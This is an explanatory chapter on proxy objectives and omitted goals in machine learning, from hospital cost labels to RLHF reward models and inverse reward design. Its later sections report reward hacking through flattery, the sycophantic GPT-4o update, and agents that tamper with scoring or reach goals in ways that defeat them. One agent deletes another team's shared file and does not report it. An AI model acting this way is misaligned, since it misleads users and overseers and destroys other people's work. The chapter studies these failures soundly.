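Predicting cost gives the place to A, predicting illness gives it to B, and the index with equal weights gives it to C. C gets the place for any weight on cost between about 0.36 and 0.57.

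Watson-Daniels and colleagues applied the method to an artificial copy of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. The weights that selected the most Black patients were 5% on total costs, 0% on avoidable costs and 95% on chronic illnesses. Across the different targets, the share of selected patients who were Black varied by more than 10 percentage points, while the share of costs or illnesses that the selected patients accounted for mostly varied by less than 5 points.

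They also compared this freedom with the more familiar freedom to choose among models that predict the same target about equally well. Switching between those models could change the decision for about 1 to 2% of patients, while changing the weights on the three targets could change it for nearly 5%. The comparison is rough because the two percentages have different denominators, but it suggests that developers may have less room to find a fairer model if they keep one fixed label than if they vary the weights on several targets.

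The freedom to choose weights makes some decisions arbitrary, as does the freedom to choose among equally accurate models of one target. But when the programme had room for 10% of patients, more than half of those selected would have got a place whatever the weights. Finding the weights that favour one group doesn't show that those weights measure need best. That requires a separate argument, which here rests on the evidence that Black patients with the same scores were sicker.

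Keeping predictions separate until the end also makes it easier to change priorities. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares two ways to deal with errors that are not equally bad. In the pneumonia project, for instance, one setting made a missed death thirty times as costly as a false alarm. A developer can put that ratio into the training objective. Alternatively, the model can learn plain probabilities, and the hospital can treat a patient as high risk whenever the probability of death is at least

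$$\frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}} + c_{\text{FN}}} = \frac{1}{1 + 30} \approx 3.2\%$$

where $c_{\text{FP}}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_{\text{FN}}$ is the cost of a missed death.

Training with weighted errors can in theory give the same decisions as learning plain probabilities and then applying a threshold, but training also includes penalties on complexity, which pull scores towards the middle. A model trained with weighted errors may stop distinguishing a patient with a 2% risk from one with a 5% risk, and nobody can recover that distinction if the hospital revises the weights. Gans proves that learning plain probabilities is at least as good for every decision, but only if weighting the errors makes extra information less valuable to the learner. Some common ways of setting the weights don't meet this condition. Weighting the errors can also be better if the people using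 the predictions find it too hard to apply the right threshold.

### Learned rewards for language models

The label for a language model is harder still to choose, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Developers usually start with a model that has learned to continue text. People then compare pairs of its answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Further training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write this last step as

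$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probability of each answer $y$ to a request $x$, and $r$ is the learned reward. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

The reward compresses truthfulness, tone, safety and much else into a single number. Wang and colleagues argue that this compression tends to preserve features that are easy to detect and often accompany good answers, such as length, polite wording, neat formatting and agreement with the user. A language model can then raise its score by producing more of those features without giving better answers. Researchers call this reward hacking.

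Suppose the reward is $0.7q + 0.3s$, where $q$ is an answer's true quality and $s$ is a spurious feature such as flattery. An answer with $q = 0.8$ and no flattery scores 0.56. A worse answer with $q = 0.5$ and full flattery ($s = 1$) scores 0.65. Full flattery adds as much reward as $0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$ points of quality, so a flattering answer can outscore one that is considerably better.

How much harm this does depends on how hard training pushes. The best solution to the formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the starting model gives the plain answer 90% of the time and the flattering one 10% of the time, the outcome is:

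| Weight $\beta$ | Flattering answers | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 0.02 | 91% | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.65 | 0.50 |

A developer who tracks only the reward would prefer the last row. Gans analyses the same multiplication and finds that it improves quality when the reward matches true quality, but can amplify the error when the two differ.

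Other sources of reward also have gaps. If an AI system judges the answers instead of people, the reward reflects that system's blind spots. For mathematics and programming, developers often use automatic checks of the final result. These are harder to fool with flattery, but a correct guess with invented reasoning can score as well as a sound derivation. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that reward hacking is an inevitable result of compression combined with strong optimisation. The example supports their caution in calling this a hypothesis, because the same reward would have improved quality if the better answer had also been the more polite one.

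### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because of a problem like this. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to restore the previous version on 28 April. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that its answers were geared towards pleasing users at the expense of quality. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

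OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combined several reward signals, for things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably added to the sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of each change.

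A small change in the weight given to user ratings can change which answer scores highest. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66, but at 30% the flattering answer does, 0.69 to 0.68.

OpenAI's written guidelines for model behaviour explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and the primary training signal gave some weight to avoiding it, but none of the tests that decided whether to release the model measured it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the favourable numbers. User approval had therefore influenced both the reward and the release decision, so the decision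 was not an independent check on the reward.

In its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records a user's immediate reaction to an answer, but bad advice may cause harm weeks later. Hospital costs have a similar weakness as a label. They are easy to collect and usually informative, but they miss some of the people the system is supposed to help.

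### Keeping helpfulness and harm apart

One way to stop a popular answer from outweighing a dangerous one is to score the two qualities separately. A method called Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness, $r$, and another to score harm, $c$. The language model then trains on

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

with the weight on harm rising whenever average harm exceeds the limit $d$, as in Lagrangian training for fairness.

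Consider three possible answers to a risky medical question:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm | Helpfulness minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| General advice with a warning | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Full instructions | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The simple difference selects the full instructions. A limit of 0.2 on harm rules them out and selects the general advice. A fixed penalty could do the same only with a suitable weight.

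Separate scores also let a developer tighten the limit on harm without collecting new judgements of helpfulness. Gans gives a related argument against fixing one set of weights during training. If developers are uncertain about their aims, or have several, a model focused on one combination of aims is less useful for the others.

The constraint applies to an average, so a model can meet it even if a few of its answers are very harmful. The harm score is also a learned proxy, and a model might satisfy it by adding warnings without changing the substance of its answers. The two scores cover only two goals. If neither measures flattery, a sycophantic answer can score as both helpful and harmless.

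### Cheating by AI agents

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. An agent can sometimes satisfy the test for a task without doing the task. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often this happens. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The results include:

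| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

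The differences are large, and two of Google's own models are among the furthest apart, so knowing who developed a model helps little in predicting its score. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide whether the cheating is concentrated in a few of them. A model that cheated every time in two scenarios and never in the others would score 8%, and so would one that cheated 8% of the time in every scenario. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't enter training data, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether each case counts as cheating.

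These rates don't show what caused the behaviour. The agent that deleted the file may have been trained on an objective that rewarded free space and left out protecting other people's work, or one that included this goal but gave it too little weight. The agent may also have failed to apply its training to an unfamiliar situation, or not checked who was using the file. A low rate is equally ambiguous, since a developer could achieve it with better rewards, training against known forms of cheating, or instructions added after training. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the training rewards and repeat the test.

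## Finding the goals that were left out

Designers can't add a goal to an objective until somebody notices it is missing. They can look for missing goals before training, while choosing among models, and after a model goes into use.

### Eight questions before training

Enni and Assent propose that developers write down their answers to eight questions about a model's design. The pneumonia project from the 1990s did not use this method, but its answers might have looked like this:

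| Question | Answer for the pneumonia model |
|---|---|
| What should the model achieve? | Find patients who can safely stay at home |
| What are good examples of the behaviour? | Records of patients treated in hospital |
| Which features of the examples are relevant? | 46 findings about each patient |
| What kinds of pattern should the model use? | If-then rules, in one version |
| How does the learner compare models? | By errors in predicting death in hospital |
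| How does it search for the best one? | By ranking the rules and adding them one at a time |
| What form does the output take? | "Low risk" or "high risk" |
| How will developers test the model where people use it? | No plan beyond records of other patients |

The purpose is about patients at home, but the examples, the objective and the test are nearly all about patients in hospital. This mismatch is easier to see when the answers are side by side.

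Later researchers can also check written answers. Developers of image networks had assumed that their models recognise objects by building up shapes, but later experiments found that the models relied heavily on texture. Enni and Assent compare their method to registering an experiment in advance, and say it also helps to distinguish design mistakes from coding mistakes.

They illustrate the method with an invented image classifier and don't test whether it catches omitted goals. The pneumonia researchers had stated their assumption that a low risk in hospital meant a low risk at home, but no one noticed the problem until doctors saw a specific rule about asthma. None of the eight questions is directly about who else the model will affect, so a team could answer all of them without mentioning, for example, whether patients return to normal activity.

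### Asking the people affected

Developers who try to imagine what the affected people want may guess wrong. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, tested how well people can guess what welfare claimants want.

In the first study, 987 Americans, about a fifth of them claimants, considered an AI program that would decide welfare claims faster than a public servant but wrongly reject more people. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). Claimants' ratings averaged 5.9 points lower than non-claimants'. When non-claimants tried to answer as claimants would, they overestimated claimants' support for the program by 6.4 points.

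The second study involved 1,462 people in Britain, about half of whom received a benefit called Universal Credit. This time the researchers paid people for accurate guesses. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' support by 4.2 points, while claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they knew claimants or had claimed other benefits.

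In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of programs. Claimants gave accuracy nearly as much weight as non-claimants did, but gave speed only about half as much. An agency that introduces AI to give claimants faster decisions may therefore overestimate how much they value speed.

A survey of the general public would hide this difference. If claimants are a fifth of the population and their ratings average 5.9 points lower than everyone else's, the overall average is 4.7 points above the claimants' and only 1.2 points below everyone else's.

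These are modest gaps on a 100-point scale, and the programs were hypothetical. The researchers also chose speed and accuracy in advance, so their surveys could measure how people weigh those two goals but were unlikely to reveal a third. Open discussion is better for finding omitted goals. For example, Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to screening every welfare applicant by algorithm, and questions about error rates would not have brought up that objection.

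### Finding another explanation

Sometimes experts can recognise a bad reason when they see it but can't list the bad reasons beforehand. Ross and colleagues designed a procedure for this case, "find another explanation", which uses their penalty on input gradients without any human marks:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way.
2. Mark the inputs with the largest gradients, often those at least 67% as large as the biggest one.
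3. Train a new model with a penalty on the gradients of the marked inputs.
4. Add the new model's largest gradients to the marks and train again. Stop when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change.

An expert then compares the models and chooses one. In the X-ray example, the first model might rely on the sticker. The second would have to use the shadow on the lung, and a third would have no useful input left. A radiologist would choose the second model.

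On Toy Color, where either of two rules classified every image, the first two models found one rule each and the third did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored test accuracy to its level on ordinary digits, although in some cases the last models began to use the misleading grey squares again. On Iris-Cancer, later models did worse on the training data but better on test data that lacked the misleading flower measurements. The procedure also worked on real online posts about atheism and Christianity, where successive models relied on different words and training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

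To choose between models, the expert must be able to see how they differ. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients are hard to interpret when single inputs, such as pixels, mean little to people. If one model uses a digit's colour and another uses its shape, the gradients for both may highlight the same pixels. An explanation also gives no information about goals unrelated to the inputs, such as how many people an advert reaches.

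The procedure can also discard a good input along with a bad one. If the first X-ray model gives the shadow and the sticker equal weight, both have the largest gradient, so step 2 marks both and the second model is penalised for using either. This could easily happen because the usual mild penalty on large weights favours equal weights when two inputs fit the data equally well.

Accuracy on data similar to the training data is a poor substitute for an expert's judgment when choosing between models, because the model that uses a shortcut may well score highest. Ross and colleagues suggest asking people to review the examples on which the models disagree, which would direct the expert's time to cases where the choice of model matters.

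### Testing what nobody optimised

A finished model needs tests on criteria that played no part in its training. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) measured how correcting a model's unfairness on one characteristic, such as sex, affects its fairness on another, such as race. They tried 11 correction methods on five datasets with two characteristics each, using four kinds of model and three fairness measures, which made 120 combinations per method. Fairness for the ignored characteristic got worse in 57.5% of combinations on average, and in 88.3% for the worst method.

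The average is less alarming than it sounds. Results vary between runs, so even a method with no effect on the ignored characteristic would seem to reduce fairness about half the time. The share of combinations with a large and statistically significant decline is more informative. It averaged 29.1% and ranged from 1.7% to 69.2%. For reweighting, the method Amsterdam used, it was 2.5%.

One of the worst methods changes a model's least certain predictions to favour the disadvantaged group. Suppose a company uses it to correct for sex in a hiring model that favours white men. The model will often be uncertain about white women and non-white men, since each group has one advantage and one disadvantage. The correction moves some jobs from non-white men to white women, so the gap between races grows.

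Correcting for both characteristics at once reduced accuracy only slightly more, by 2.4% on average instead of 2.1%. But the drop in F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, roughly doubled from 0.8% to 1.7%. A team that tracked only accuracy would have missed most of this added decline in performance.

More tests also produce more false alarms. If a team checks 40 unrelated gaps at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about two apparent problems by chance. It can recheck them on new data before it changes the model.

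Stored records may also differ from the cases a model is used on, so Enni and Assent ask about testing in the real setting. In a staged pilot, an organisation tries the model on a few real cases while staff check its decisions, and expands its use only if the results are satisfactory. Amsterdam found in its pilot that Smart Check's bias had reversed, so the city stopped before using it on everyone.

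A small pilot can still miss rare harm. If a model seriously harms 1 person in 1,000, a pilot with 500 people has about a 61% chance of including no such case. With 3,000 people, the chance falls to 5%. Harm that takes longer to appear than the pilot lasts will go unnoticed however many people take part.

### Updating the objective

Once a test reveals a missing goal, designers can revise the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask whether regular revisions can prevent the losses they derive in their theorems on omitted attributes. In this version of their model, a person checks the state of the world at fixed intervals and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off.

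Without further assumptions, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch the system off immediately, because the system could destroy a great deal of community well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the proxy.

The person then builds each proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity (the true value gained per unit of resources). On the content recommendation platform, these are initially revenue and engagement quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any rise in such a proxy also raises true value, as long as the system stays close enough to the state for which the person chose the proxy.

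If revenue and engagement quality rise together and the other two attributes shrink in proportion, true value increases from 19.66 to 19.99, just below the maximum of 20. Revenue, engagement quality and well-being are then all about 4.92 and have equal sensitivity. The guarantee for a two-attribute proxy no longer applies at that point, so the person has to stop the system or try something else.

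To reach the maximum, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine regular updates with a rule against changing omitted attributes. Each new proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, so the system keeps moving resources to where they are worth more. The platform would end with all four attributes at 5.

Updating the proxy works only if the system changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks and doesn't interfere with the person's ability to make updates. The person must also see the full state and know which attributes matter most at that moment. In the model, designers omit goals because they can't write all of them into the objective. The theorem doesn't help with a goal that nobody has thought of, because somebody who can compare the sensitivity of well-being with that of revenue already knows that well-being matters.

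### Treating the objective as evidence

A system may meet a new situation before anyone has updated its objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes making the system cautious then by treating the stated reward (the score the system tries to maximise) as evidence about what the designer wanted, instead of as a complete definition of it.

In one example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The test maps have grass and dirt but no lava, so the reward doesn't account for lava. If the robot later meets lava and follows the reward literally, it may drive straight through.

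The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the list of weights in the stated reward, and $w^*$ is the list the designer intended. The vector $\tilde\phi$ describes the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training, such as the average number of steps on grass. A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$.

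The training maps had no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever the robot does. A designer who wanted a 10-point penalty for lava and one who didn't mind lava could have written the same reward. The stated reward therefore gives no information about lava, and the probabilities of those two intentions don't change.

The robot then chooses the route with the best result under the least favourable plausible reward. Suppose crossing the lava saves 4 steps at 1 point each. Crossing gains 4 points if lava is harmless but loses 6 if it carries a 10-point penalty, so the robot goes round. A less cautious robot that chose by the average would cross if the penalty had a 25% probability, because crossing would gain 1.5 points on average.

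In simulations with lava on 5% of the test map, robots that used the method avoided it better than robots that followed the reward literally. This was true even when the robots had no lava detector, only 50 numerical readings for each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when their reward depended on a classifier's labels for the terrain, the literal ones because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, and the others because the labels have no simple linear relation to the readings, which made it harder to work out which rewards the designer might have intended.

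Designers can provide more evidence by writing a separate reward for each of several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines these into a single reward and reports that this reduced designers' work and improved performance.

The cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer about unfamiliar things. The method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes one close to the intended reward. The only assumption *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes about that set is that a system can give each reward a starting probability and update it at least approximately.

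Inverse reward design helps when the missing goal didn't matter in the designer's tests but matters later. It can mislead when the system's behavior was already harming that goal during the tests. If diversity had collapsed while the platform was being tested and its designers hadn't noticed, the method would treat their choice of reward as evidence that they didn't mind.

### Whether a known goal belongs in the loss

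Adding a missing goal to the loss, though a natural step after finding one, can make results worse, even as measured by the new loss. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found cases of this in *Misaligned by Design*.

They trained a network on a collection of 91,324 chest X-rays, each with one label, such as pneumonia or no disease. They supposed that errors on pneumonia cases matter 99 times as much as errors on other cases. One version of the network had this weight in its training loss. The other trained without weights, and the researchers adjusted its probabilities afterwards with

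$$p_y = \frac{w_y\, q_y}{\sum_{k} w_k\, q_k}$$

where $q_y$ is the model's probability for label $y$ and $w_y$ is the weight of that label. If the model gives pneumonia a 2% probability, the adjusted figure is $1.98/(1.98 + 0.98)$, or 67%, so the system reports pneumonia.

They repeated the comparison for three other lung or heart conditions, and for cats and maple trees in two collections of small photographs. The table gives averages over five runs. Weighted loss counts errors with the 99-to-1 weights, so lower is better. The decision score counts correct labels with the same weights, so higher is better:

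| Label with the extra weight | Weighted loss: weights in training | Weighted loss: weights afterwards | Decision score: weights in training | Decision score: weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (cloudy areas in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
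| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

For pneumonia, training without weights and adjusting afterwards reduced the weighted loss by 7%, and the worst of five runs with this method beat the best run with weights in training. Without the adjustment, the unweighted network did worse than the weighted one.

The effect on decisions was smaller, and there was none for two of the conditions. Only about 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia. At that rate, the test set would contain roughly 55 such images, so a few of them could noticeably change the decision score. Repeating the training five times doesn't remove this uncertainty if the test images stay the same. Three of the same researchers found only a small benefit in earlier work that treated pneumonia as a yes/no question.

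Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating a loss's effect on which answer the model gives from its effect on how much the model gains by telling cases apart. The 99-to-1 weights get the answers right but can reduce the gain from learning. With those weights, the best prediction is 96% for a patient with a 20% chance of pneumonia and 99% for a patient with a 60% chance, so distinguishing the two patients reduces the loss only slightly. Without weights, the best predictions are 20% and 60%, and confusing the patients increases the loss substantially.

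The experiments establish the difference in performance more firmly than the reason for it, and this explanation may be incomplete. Autor and colleagues note that the weights have the opposite effect at very low probabilities, and most patients in this data probably had a very low chance of pneumonia. A chance of 0.5% becomes 33% and a chance of 2% becomes 67%, so the weighted loss separates those patients well. Another possible cause is less stable learning, since about 190 pneumonia images would carry nearly a quarter of the total weight in training.

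### When adjusting afterwards is not an option

Adjusting a model's decisions after training requires trustworthy probabilities for the outcomes that matter. A hospital that buys software with only "yes" and "no" outputs has nothing to adjust. If the model predicts patients' costs, changing the cut-off won't recover their medical needs, so the hospital needs a model trained on a different label. If a model relies on the sticker instead of the lung, its probabilities contain no information about the lung, so the data or the training has to change.

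Using a separate threshold for each group is an adjustment of this kind for fairness between groups, but the decision-maker has to know each person's group and be legally allowed to use that information. Autor and colleagues leave fairness, changes in the population and sequences of decisions to future research.

This remedy is hardest to apply to sequences of decisions. An X-ray model chooses from a short list of labels, and a hospital can reweight every one. An AI agent freeing up storage can take a vast number of sequences of actions, and nobody has a reliable probability of harm for each. Developers can block some actions, for instance by denying the agent permission to delete other teams' files, but they still have to rely on training for harms that they can't turn into such a rule.
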